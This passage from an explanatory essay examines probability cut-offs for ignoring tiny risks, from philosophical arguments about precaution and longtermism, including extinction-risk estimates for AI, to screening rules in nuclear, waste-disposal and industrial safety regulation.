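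She could then weigh the evidence on both sides, acting on a threat if there is some scientific evidence for it and no good evidence that its probability is below the limit. This lets her ignore the world war that might follow a day off, because there is no evidence for it, and the food additives, because there is good evidence that their risk is tiny. She would still take precautions against a poorly understood substance with some signs of toxicity. Swedish law has used a similar standard. Sandin and colleagues note that the country's 1985 chemicals legislation required a "reasonable scientific foundation" for precautionary measures.

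This test combines the two measures better than a probability limit alone, but it still has sharp boundaries, and someone must decide how much evidence is enough. Carter and Peterson point out that it seems sensible to demand less evidence when the possible damage is greater, but people disagree about how bad the damage would be. In 2012, for example, the sighting of a cave spider believed extinct delayed a 15-million-dollar highway project in Texas for several weeks. Environmentalists and construction workers disagreed sharply about how much the spider's extinction would matter.

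### Admitting only realistic catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner builds a standard of plausibility into his version of precaution. He starts from maximin, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. As a general rule this is far too cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, it prefers an option that yields 7 or 6 to one that yields 15 or 5, even if the 15 is 99 per cent certain. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner applies maximin only when four conditions hold:

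1. The decision-maker cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or has only very insecure knowledge of it.
2. She cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin can guarantee.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes she considers are realistic, meaning that she counts only credible threats.

At the original plant, the first condition fails because the company knows that the hazard has a probability of one in ten million. Suppose instead that the company has no reliable estimate, but its engineers can describe a credible way for the hazard to arise. The safeguard guarantees 90, running without it would add only 10, and the possible loss is unacceptable, so maximin applies and selects B.

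If the safeguard can fail and an idle plant can lead to a disastrous blackout, all three options have the same worst outcome and maximin cannot choose between them. Only the requirement of realism can then help, by excluding the failed safeguard and the blackout if they are too far-fetched. The requirement then functions as a de minimis limit without a numerical threshold. The philosopher David Resnik, whose version of precaution also requires threats to be plausible, distinguishes plausibility from probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that scientists can judge a threat plausible by how well it fits with precedent and other knowledge, even if they think it almost impossible.

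The impossibility results count much less against Gardiner's principle, because it applies where people know little or nothing about likelihoods. Peterson's and Stefánsson's proofs require at least some comparisons of likelihood, and Stefánsson explicitly excludes complete ignorance. However, Gardiner's principle gives no guidance about a well-measured risk, such as the original hazard at the plant.

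*The Precautionary Principle* (2014) instead narrows the screen by the kind of harm, reserving precaution for systemic harm that could bring total, irreversible ruin, such as the end of humanity or of all life on Earth. An explosion at a single plant would be local, so the company could treat it as an ordinary risk and choose by expected utility. This leaves most everyday decisions unaffected, but when every available policy could conceivably lead to ruin, a decision-maker still needs a way to tell which of those possibilities are realistic.

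## What the screens say about human extinction

Even if precaution applies only to total ruin, people still have to decide how likely ruin must be before they act on it. Philosophers discuss this mainly in connection with longtermism, the view that the effects of our acts on the far future matter most morally. The usual argument for longtermism is that so many people could live in the future that even a tiny cut in the chance of human extinction has more expected value than almost anything the same effort could achieve today. If people may ignore tiny probabilities, this argument seems to fail. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) divides this objection into three arguments and defends longtermism against it.

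### Are the risks too small?

What Kosonen calls the Low Risks Argument runs as follows:

1. People should ignore outcomes with a probability below some threshold.
2. The probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) is below that threshold.
3. People should therefore choose as if no such catastrophe will happen.

She replies that the second premise is false. These are the estimates she collected for the next hundred years, with the upper bound on natural extinction converted here from a yearly figure:

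| Risk | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from an asteroid at least 10 km across | 1 in 15 billion | A 1 in 150 million chance of an impact, times a 1 per cent chance that it kills everyone |
| Existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet | 1 in a million | Judgement of the philosopher Toby Ord, 2020 |
| Extinction from any natural cause | At most about 1 in 870 | Upper bound from humanity's record of survival, 2019 |
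| Extinction-level pandemic | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50 | Range across several methods, 2017 |
| Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Ord's judgement |
| AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction | At least 1 in 1,000 | A deliberately low reading of a survey of AI researchers |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 1 in 10 | Ord's judgement |
| Existential catastrophe from any cause | 1 in 6 | Ord's judgement |

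The most recently updated estimates are those for AI. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It published the answers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. About a tenth of the nearly 20,000 people invited replied, and the sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies. In the 2023 round, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent for a similar question put to people about to attend an event on the subject at Harvard.

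Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and the computer scientist Eric Xing argues that an AI system would struggle to make a deadly virus because every step has to go right.

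These objections are good reasons to distrust the numbers, but they aren't enough to support the second premise. Even if an estimate of 10 per cent were a hundred thousand times too high, the risk would still meet a regulator's cut-off of one in a million. Xing's point is a reason to lower the probability of one route to extinction, but a critic would have to show that the combined probability of all routes is below the cut-off.

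The argument is stronger for asteroids. The risk from a large asteroid is below one in a million, though far above Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion. The middle estimate for pandemics that Kosonen uses, 1 in 22,000, is above one in a million but below Buffon's threshold of one in ten thousand. This estimate is the geometric mean of the estimates from the two methods that gave the lowest results.

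### A year, a century or an hour

The table gives probabilities for a century, but a cut-off doesn't have to use that period. If Ord's one-in-six risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 0.18 per cent a year, five in a million a day and two in ten million an hour. Someone who applied a cut-off of one in a million to each hour separately would ignore the entire risk. Kosonen makes the same point with outcomes such as extinction by asteroid between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. She thinks no acceptable way of dividing outcomes could lead people to ignore a risk of one in six.

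That rules out an hour as the period, but it does not establish that a century is right. Over a long enough period, every risk exceeds the threshold. At a constant rate, the risk from large asteroids would reach one in a million after about 1.5 million years, and humanity will almost certainly die out eventually from some cause. So a person who states a threshold without a period has not yet said which risks she will ignore.

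Repeated choices raise the same difficulty. Suppose the hazard at the plant would end humanity, and the company runs the plant without the safeguard a million times. On each run the hazard has an independent probability of $10^{-7}$, which is below the cut-off, so the company ignores it. The probability of catastrophe at some point in the series is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 0.095,$$

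or about 9.5 per cent. By leaving out the safeguard, the company saves at most 10 million units of utility over the whole series, against an expected loss of about 950 million. The total risk reaches one in a million after only about ten runs.

Monton and Nicholas Smith (not the Martin Smith of the normic theory) both propose evaluating similar choices together. The company would then stop discounting the risk, because the total is above the threshold. Kosonen points out that this assumes a rational agent can commit to future choices. A company that cannot do so will reason before the last run that the earlier ones are over and only a one-in-ten-million risk remains. It could have reasoned the same way before each earlier run. A company that maximizes expected utility needs no such commitment, because the safeguard is worth its price on each run taken alone.

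The 9.5 per cent figure also depends on the runs being independent. Suppose instead that the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a certain reaction is physically possible, and that the reaction would happen on the first run if it could happen at all. A million runs would then be no more dangerous than one, and a safe first run would show the company that the reaction was impossible.

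### Why extinction may not be in the tail

Kosonen argues that tail discounting, which trims the extremes at both ends of a prospect, probably would not remove extinction, even though most people would place it among the worst outcomes. Human and animal suffering might make the value of the world negative, and the future could go on that way, which would be worse than extinction. If the probability of such futures is above the threshold, they fill the bottom tail, and extinction lies further up, among the outcomes that count.

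The effect of trimming one in a million from the bottom depends on two probabilities:

| Chance of a future worse than extinction | Chance of extinction | Effect on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | Removed entirely |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | Counts in full |
| None | 1 in 10 | Loses one part in 100,000 |

The first two rows require Kosonen's argument. On this view, whether people should guard against a very improbable extinction depends on how likely something even worse is. This is as odd as the earlier result, in which the company's decision to install its safeguard depended on the danger next door. Someone who thinks a future worse than extinction is practically impossible would ignore the asteroid, while a more pessimistic person with the same astronomical data would not.

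In the last row, extinction is so likely that trimming hardly affects it, even if it is the worst possible outcome. So anyone who accepts the survey figures for AI doesn't need the argument about worse futures.

When extinction counts, each small change in its probability counts too. A donation that lowers the risk by one in ten billion gets its full weight, even though that change is ten thousand times smaller than the cut-off. Trimming differences from a baseline instead would remove the donation's effect. That version gives results similar to those of the third argument, about the difference one person can make.

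### Is the future large enough?

The Small Future Argument accepts that extinction is likely enough to consider but denies that preventing it is worth so much:

1. Reducing the risk of extinction does more good than the best near-term spending only if the expected number of future people is large enough.
2. That number is so large mainly because humanity might settle space or create digital minds.
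3. Both possibilities are improbable enough to ignore.
4. Without them, the expected number of future people is too small.

Kosonen tests the conclusion with an imaginary donor, Shivani, who has $10,000. By paying for mosquito nets through the Against Malaria Foundation, she would save about 2.5 lives. To compete with that, her donation must lead to more than 2.5 additional lives in the far future in expectation. The figures for AI safety assume that the risk is 0.1 per cent and that spending a billion dollars would cut it by a hundredth. Shivani's share of that cut is

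$$0.001\times 0.01\times \frac{10{,}000}{10^{9}}=10^{-10}.$$

She therefore needs an expected 25 billion future people for AI safety to match the nets. Kosonen assumes a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years:

| Use of $10,000 | Cut in extinction risk | Future people needed | Expected survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
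| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The upper bound on natural extinction implies an expected future of at least 87,000 years, or about 12 trillion people. This is more than enough for AI safety to pass, but not pandemic prevention or asteroid detection. Pandemic prevention would also pass if humanity lasted another million years, roughly the average for hominin species. Asteroid detection would pass only if humanity lasted for more than half of the billion or so years that the Earth will remain habitable. Kosonen adds that it would be overconfident to treat space settlement and digital minds as nearly impossible, since no known physical law rules them out.

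Shivani's reply is therefore strong for AI safety and weak for asteroids. Even for AI, it depends on how much a billion dollars can achieve, the least certain number in the calculation. If the money did a thousandth as much good as she assumes, she would need 25 trillion future people, and humanity would have to last about 180,000 years. But if the risk were 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent and a billion dollars still cut it by a hundredth, 250 million people would be enough, fewer than are born in two years at Kosonen's population.

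This calculation omits the fact that an act's effects become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) built two models that allow for this. In these models, longtermist spending did well for someone who simply maximises expected value and does not mind relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, though, its advantage came largely from those tiny probabilities. Someone who holds such a view and also uses a cut-off has a better case for the Small Future Argument than Kosonen's figures suggest.

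High estimates of the risk do not automatically help longtermists either. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving each century, roughly the odds that the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation of surviving this one. The expected number of people living after the next hundred years would then be only about 10 billion, and Shivani's one in ten billion would add one life, fewer than the nets save. She could reply that when the risk is higher, her money can also reduce it by more. In a simple model that Kosonen takes from Ord and from the philosopher David Thorstad, these two effects cancel exactly. If the risk is the same in every century, whatever its level, removing a given fraction of this century's risk is worth that fraction of one century of human life, which is about 14 billion lives. Thorstad concludes that pessimism supports an overwhelming concern with extinction only if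 the risk will fall sharply after a short dangerous period, and he doubts that it will.

### One donor's difference

Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 shows how easily people confuse a probability with a change in probability. Buffon based his threshold of one in ten thousand on the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day. Condorcet based his on the difference between that chance for a man of 47 and for a man of 37, which he thought nobody would worry about. For extinction, screening the probability and screening the change give opposite results. Every estimate in the table puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above both thresholds, but the change that Shivani can make to that chance is far below both.

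The No Difference Argument relies on the change:

1. People should ignore states with a probability below some threshold.
2. The state in which one person's act decides whether an existential catastrophe happens has a probability below it.
3. That person should therefore ignore the possibility of making a difference.

In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the three. It fits baseline state discounting, with doing nothing as the baseline. There are three states: the catastrophe happens whatever Shivani does, her donation prevents it, or it doesn't happen regardless of what she does. The probability that her donation prevents it is one in ten billion, so she ignores that state and buys the nets. On the same assumptions, she would have to give about 100 million dollars to AI safety for her chance of preventing the catastrophe to reach one in a million. No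 donation would be enough for asteroids, because the entire risk is only 1 in 15 billion.

The argument also has some intuitive appeal, since almost any act might have a tiny effect on humanity's survival. Kosonen retells a story by David Balfour in which a stranger in a pub claims that buying him a pint will keep a brewery's vaccine laboratory open and so save the world from a deadly disease. A person who took every such possibility seriously would have to ask whether each act was the one least likely to end humanity.

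Kosonen first replies that the division into three states is arbitrary. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways, some worse than others, and each could count as a separate state. But if states are separate whenever their outcomes differ in value, someone might ignore a high chance of preventing a catastrophe because it is spread over enough scenarios. Baseline state discounting would also sometimes favour a dominated option, as it did with the red and blue tickets.

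A defender has a fairly good answer to the charge that the grouping is arbitrary. "The states in which my act decides whether humanity survives" is a natural group, and the example of the company with five valves also required grouping states whose outcomes were not exactly equal. Violating dominance is the more serious fault, but it is a fault of the discounting method in general.

### Risks that many people create or could prevent

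Kosonen's second reply does not depend on how anyone divides the states. It concerns cases like Chappell's asteroid, where nobody launches a missile because each one alone would make so little difference. The philosopher Derek Parfit called such a case an Each-We Dilemma, because each person does better by a theory's standards while the group does worse. To avoid it, Kosonen says, people who discount must consider whether they and others together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She then argues:

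1. If people should consider their joint effect, Shivani should not ignore extinction, because she and the other donors have a non-negligible chance of preventing it.
2. If they should not, discounting leads to Each-We Dilemmas and is implausible.
3. Either way, discounting does not undermine longtermism.

The first step depends on the threshold more than Kosonen suggests. On her figures, a billion dollars for AI safety lowers the risk by one in 100,000, which is above a regulator's threshold of one in a million but below Buffon's. Spending 250 billion dollars on health systems would lower the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1 per cent of 1 in 22,000, or about one in 2.2 million. Even a regulator who considered the joint effect of all that spending could therefore ignore the reduction. Kosonen allows that people may be unable to affect some existential risks even together, and large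 asteroids are the obvious candidate.

Groups can also create a risk that none of their members would create alone. Suppose a million companies each run one unprotected plant, and each plant has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of ending humanity. As with the million runs, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent, even though each company's contribution is below the cut-off. One remedy is to set a limit for the total risk and divide it among the companies. If the total must not exceed one in a million, each plant is allowed a risk of about one in a trillion, which every plant exceeds by a factor of a hundred thousand.

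Under expected utility, no company needs to divide the total risk. Given the other plants, a company that leaves out its safeguard raises the chance of extinction by slightly less than one in ten million, since one of the others may end humanity anyway. The expected loss is still about 905, against a saving of 10. If they all use the same values, every company installs the safeguard, however many others there are. The companies therefore cannot justify ignoring the risk they create together unless they apply a cut-off, in which case they need some further reason to look beyond their own share.

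Kosonen considers several such reasons. A group might have a duty to prevent a catastrophe, and each member a duty to do her part. Julia Nefsky argues that a person can help cause a result even if it would have happened without her, as long as it is still uncertain whether enough people will act. A rule-consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best effects if people accepted them, would presumably adopt a rule of reducing existential risks. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates about the world, one person's choice is evidence of what similar people will do.

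Each of these has limits. Evidential decision theory helps only if other people are similar enough for one person's choice to be good evidence of theirs. If someone judges acts purely by the effects she can bring about, it is unclear why the chance of success of a group she does not control should matter. Appealing to a group also requires deciding who belongs to it. If only people alive today count, the risks they ignore may still add up to a disastrous total for later generations. If every agent anywhere counts, Shivani's duties could depend on how many distant aliens face similar choices, and with enough of them she might never be allowed to ignore any small probability.

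Adding up people's chances also makes sense only when those chances are at least partly independent. If a vast number of people pay Pascal's mugger, the probability that anyone receives the promised reward hardly rises, because he either has magical powers or does not. The cut-off therefore still applies when we consider the group.

### Small chances of disaster in US law

US agencies have not applied one consistent rule to the risk of extinction. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) reported that the Supreme Court has in some circumstances allowed agencies to round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. He also found that some agencies commonly ignore risks simply because their probability is below a threshold.

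Official analysis leaves out other disasters without applying any threshold. Some of the climate models that the government used to calculate the social cost of carbon did not consider extreme warming. As of 2022, no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment had tried to value reducing pandemics, controlling hostile AI or preventing bioterrorism. Critics can challenge the number in an explicit cut-off, but they may not notice when a risk is simply left out.

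Phillips-Robins proposed that agencies submit yearly plans on catastrophic risks and stop ignoring risks just because they fall below an arbitrary threshold. He wanted agencies to start from cost-benefit analysis rather than a precautionary principle. A precautionary principle with a threshold would need a different one for each kind of disaster, since a 0.01 per cent risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001 per cent risk of a laboratory leaking a new pathogen is not. Setting those thresholds requires estimates of both probability and harm, and an agency with those estimates can do the full cost-benefit analysis.

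The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at 600 trillion dollars. An agency that ignores every risk below one in a million could then ignore an expected loss of nearly 600 million dollars. The plant's risk of one in ten million would be an expected loss of 60 million. But using Posner's figure could also lead to excessive caution. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of producing a "strangelet", a form of matter that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. If any such suggestion justified a ban because the possible loss was so large, opponents could stop almost any project by imagining a way for it to end the world.

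Phillips-Robins has two answers to this. First, an agency should give less weight to a very uncertain estimate and more to what it already knows about similar policies, so a more extravagant claim can lower the expected value of acting on it. Second, an agency whose calculation depends heavily on a tiny probability of an enormous loss should also have to make a plausible case in words. The second requirement is itself a kind of screen, and officials could apply it as loosely as any other verbal standard. But they would apply it after calculating the expected loss, so they would know how large a loss they were dismissing.

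## Probability screens in nuclear, waste-disposal and industrial safety cases

An official who calculates the expected loss before applying a screen knows how much risk the screen removes. Engineers usually screen a long list of hazards first, then calculate only for those that remain. This screening is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The screens that regulators accept for reactors, nuclear waste and chemical sites differ in what they remove and in whether anyone adds up the risk they remove.

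### What a safety case contains

A safety case has a main claim, supporting claims, and evidence for each of these. For the plant, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to run for the next ten years with its present equipment and staff. The supporting claims could be:

- The engineers have searched thoroughly enough to find the hazards that matter.
- Each hazard is either under control or too improbable to matter.
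- The total risk from the remaining hazards is below the regulator's limit.

The evidence might include valve tests, incident records and calculations. The main claim covers only a stated use, so the company would need a new case if it switched to a more dangerous chemical.

In Britain, operators of many hazardous sites submit safety cases or safety reports to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE inspectors assess them using guidance in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. The nearest US equivalent for a reactor is the safety analysis report. According to NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), the final version must describe the facility, its design basis and its operating limits, and analyse the safety of the facility as a whole and of its parts.

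Engineers use probability screens to support the claim that some hazards are too improbable to matter. They apply the screens after identifying hazards and before calculating total risk, so a hazard screened out by mistake is missing from the total. A reviewer who checks every line of the calculation won't notice the omission, because the hazard doesn't appear there.

### Hazards and accident sequences at reactors

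Early US reactor safety reviews focused on the consequences of accidents. In the late 1940s, a committee chaired by the physicist Edward Teller asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and build equipment to prevent it. The committee judged an analysis inadequate if it could think of a worse accident that was still plausible. This plausibility requirement already screened out improbable accidents, though without a numerical threshold. In 1959 Clifford Beck, a member of the regulatory staff, conceded that nobody could define a "credible accident" objectively.

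The 2026 guide from NRC replaces the committee's imagination with a systematic search. Companies may use other methods if they can justify them. The main steps are:

1. A team of at least three people searches for initiating events, the disturbances that could start an accident. They include equipment failures and external hazards such as earthquakes, floods and accidents at nearby factories. The team starts from a blank sheet instead of an existing list.
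2. The team may screen out some of these events, but it must give a technical basis that allows for uncertainties in the design and operation of the plant.
3. It groups events that call for a similar response from the plant.
4. It works out the event sequences, meaning the combinations of equipment and operator successes and failures that could follow each group.
5. It assigns every sequence to a category, and "no event sequences should be eliminated" at this point.
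6. It picks the most demanding cases in each category for detailed analysis, and only then compares its list with those for similar plants.

The guide mentions screening both individual and grouped events, so it doesn't make clear whether grouping must come first. In the example of the five valves, that choice decided whether the company kept the hazard. The guide calls for a reason for each exclusion but not for the total probability of everything excluded. Its main protections are independent reviews of the initiating events, the sequences and the final categories.

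A 2009 standard from two US engineering societies, which NRC has endorsed for reactors cooled by ordinary water, supplies numbers. It allows an analyst to drop an external hazard other than an earthquake in any of these cases:

- The most severe event that the designers planned for cannot damage the reactor core.
- That event has a frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year, and would damage the core less than one time in ten.
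- A deliberately pessimistic calculation puts core damage from the hazard below one in a million a year.

These tests depend on consequences as well as probability, so a flood that would certainly destroy the core is not screened out merely because its frequency is just below once in 100,000 years. But the tests are applied to each hazard separately. Ten hazards that each cause core damage slightly less than once in a million years could together cause it almost once in 100,000 years, and all ten would be missing from the risk assessment.

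Truncation is a separate screen, which software applies while calculating the frequency of accidents. A reactor model can generate millions of combinations of failures, so the software drops those whose frequency is below a cut-off. The 2009 standard suggests checking the effect indirectly, by lowering the cut-off tenfold and recalculating until the changes are shrinking and the latest is below 5 per cent. Suppose the calculated frequency of core damage rises from 10.0 to 10.8 in a million per year after the first reduction, and to 11.0 after the second. The last change is less than 2 per cent, so the analyst can stop.

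This test also protects against splitting a large hazard into thousands of tiny sequences, because the total would jump once the cut-off dropped below their individual frequencies. However, the analyst could stop lowering the cut-off before that point, and the test cannot recover a hazard that was never in the model. Because a small share of accidents can account for a large share of the losses, the standard applies the test to large early releases of radioactivity as well as to core damage.

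### Initiating events or whole sequences

A threshold can apply to the event that starts an accident or to the whole sequence that leads to harm. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in a hundred years, and its backups then fail with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Suppose its main vessel also ruptures with a frequency of one in ten million a year, and nothing would contain the release. Each sequence then causes a release with a frequency of one in ten million a year. A cut-off of one in a million a year would remove both if it applied to sequences, but if it applied to initiating events, it would remove the rupture and keep the loss of power.

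In May 2025 the president ordered NRC to adopt thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks". NRC responded in 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The rule would define design basis events, which receive the most conservative analysis, and rarer beyond design basis events, which receive lighter treatment. Draft guidance would sort events by the frequency of the initiating event and some qualitative criteria. NRC prefers this to using the frequency of whole sequences, because calculating that typically requires a full risk assessment, which some applicants do not otherwise need.

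The NRC expects that the new definition could remove some non-credible events from consideration altogether, if no existing regulation specifically covers them. Regulations on particular rare events, such as the loss of all alternating-current power, would remain. Companies would also still have to analyse a substantial release of radioactive material under conservative assumptions. This analysis helps guard against screening mistakes because it tests the plant's barriers regardless of how probable the accident is.

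An industry method that the NRC has endorsed for other reactor types uses accident sequences instead. It groups similar sequences into families, then compares each family's frequency with the limits. The lowest category runs from 1 in 10,000 down to 5 in 10 million per year. Grouping first makes it harder to push an accident below the lowest limit by describing it in more detail, though the designer still decides which sequences count as similar.

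### One in 100 million a year for nuclear waste

Rules for the proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, have one of the lowest explicit probability cut-offs in US regulation. The Department of Energy must predict how much radioactivity would escape over many thousands of years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the department to consider features, events and processes, such as the properties of the rock, the decay of the containers and the interactions between them.

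The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) applies the probability screen first. The department "shall not include" anything with an estimated chance below 1 in 100 million a year, so it must exclude such an event even if it would be disastrous and easy to model. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller (2025), sets the same limit and requires the department to consider anything above it, with some exceptions.

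Under the consequence screen that follows, the department may also leave out more probable items if they would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. It has to understand an item's effects to use this exemption, whereas the probability screen requires no estimate of them.

The department ignores a further class of "unlikely" events for two of the standards, on groundwater and on people accidentally drilling into the site. NRC's *Specification of a Probability for Unlikely Features, Events and Processes* (2002) set the limit for this class. An older version of the rule, NRC's *Limits on performance assessments*, defined the class as events with a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 over 10,000 years, or between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000 a year.

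The older version also stated the main cut-off as a 1 in 10,000 chance over 10,000 years, which matches the yearly limit if the probability is constant. But the assessment now continues through the "period of geologic stability", which lasts a million years. An event exactly at the yearly limit has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in that time. Under the current rule, as reproduced at FindLaw, the department must also assess earthquakes and volcanic activity for the later period, subject to the same yearly limit.

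The limit applies to each item separately but doesn't specify how broadly the department must define an item. Suppose magma had a two in 100 million chance of reaching the repository each year. Listed as a single event, this would stay in the assessment. If an analyst instead listed magma arriving from the north, south, east and west as four equally probable events, each would have a 0.5 in 100 million chance a year, and the rule would require the department to ignore all four. A reviewer has to catch this by questioning the list, because no total of the excluded items would reveal it.

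### HSE's bands and the duty to reduce risk

HSE's limits don't delete hazards from a calculation. They sort the risk to a person into three regions, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. (COMAH refers to the British regulations on major accidents at sites with dangerous chemicals.) HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extended the approach to workplace risks in general. Its guideline limits are yearly probabilities of death:

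| Region | Worker | Member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the controls working, and still take any reasonably practicable step |

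To judge whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), HSE asks the operator to compare the risk that a measure would avoid with the sacrifice it would require in money, time and trouble. The operator must take the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The higher the initial risk, the more rigorous the argument has to be.

In the plant example, the safeguard costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 1,000, so the company must install it. The duty can also require more than expected utility does. Suppose a cost counts as grossly disproportionate only if it is more than three times the benefit. Expected utility favours the safeguard down to a hazard probability of about one in a billion, where the benefit equals the cost. Under the ALARP test, the company must install it down to about one in three billion, where the benefit is about 3.3. (HSE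 does not prescribe a single factor for all cases.)

HSE usually gives little attention to a risk below one in a million, but the legal duty still applies. The lower limit is therefore close to Adler's second kind of cut-off, which determines whether the regulator looks further. If the only danger at the plant were a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing a worker, and a cheap guard would remove it, the operator could not refuse to install the guard just because the risk was in the lowest region. HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates show.

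The limits apply to a person's total risk from all hazards. A worker who faces twenty hazards, each with a 1 in 15,000 chance of killing him in a given year, has a total yearly risk of about 1 in 750, which is unacceptable. An operator who compared each hazard separately with the limit would conclude that all twenty were tolerable. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry uses the 2001 document widely, so this mistake could occur at many sites.

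A limit on one person's risk can also miss a disaster that would kill many people at once. HSE therefore has a separate guideline for single accidents that kill at least 50 people. It regards the risk of such an accident as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The 1992 approach spread to other industries, though HSE cautioned that this didn't mean applying exactly the same limits to every risk.

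| Screen | What it removes | What comes first | Total of what it removes | Protection against splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External hazards at reactors | Whole hazards | Probability and damage together | Not required by the limits | Grouping and independent review |
| Truncation at reactors | Accident sequences | Probability | Estimated by lowering the cut-off | Strong for anything in the model |
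| US waste disposal | Features, events and processes | Probability, then consequence | Not required by the limit | None in the limit itself |
| HSE's bands | Nothing, but low risks get less scrutiny | Probability of death, then cost of prevention | Built into a person's total risk | Strong if operators use the total |

### Hundreds of chemicals below the limit

Even a correct total for one site can leave out most of a person's risk. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives the example of drinking water in which no chemical causes cancer with a probability above one in ten million a year, which would be little comfort if the water contained hundreds of such chemicals. With 300 of them, each at that limit and acting independently, the total probability of cancer would be about 3 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.2 per cent over a 70-year life.

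The National Academies chapter treats the number of chemicals as a more serious problem than the number of routes by which one chemical reaches a person. Someone might take in the same pesticide through water, air and several foods. Usually one or two of these routes account for most of the exposure, so the total is unlikely to be more than several times the largest part, and estimates of such low risks are uncertain by at least that much. When hundreds of chemicals are near the limit, there is no similar reason to expect one or two of them to account for most of the total risk.

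Regulators could limit the total risk from everything a factory releases, or from everything in the air, water or food. But a limit on drinking water would not cover risks from food, nor would a limit on one factory cover those from its neighbours. The Food and Drug Administration instead sets a strict limit for each additive, to leave room for others. Proposed limits for radiation have typically been higher, because there are far fewer sources of radiation than food additives. Limits on single items can work only if the regulator can reasonably estimate how many items there will be.

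A companion chapter, the National Academy of Engineering's *De Minimis Risk and Conflicting Social Objectives* (1986), explains part of the appeal of such limits. Some laws prohibit an agency from weighing safety against cost, and many people find the comparison offensive. A cut-off lets the agency ignore trivial risks without openly comparing the two. The ALARP test makes the comparison openly, which gives critics something specific to dispute.

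### When the argument may be wrong

Every screen so far uses an estimated probability, and the estimate depends on an argument that may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that an expert who calculates a probability of one in a billion has really calculated the probability *given that the argument is sound*. The company therefore has to correct the figure, as the analyst with the poorly supported cancer estimate did. Let *p* be the reported probability, *w* the chance that the argument is wrong, and *r* the probability of catastrophe in that case. The corrected probability is

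$$(1-w)\,p+w\,r.$$

Suppose a report puts the hazard at the plant at $10^{-9}$. The argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the hazard has a 1 per cent chance of being present. The corrected probability is then

$$0.999\times 10^{-9}+10^{-3}\times 10^{-2}\approx 10^{-5}.$$

This is ten thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

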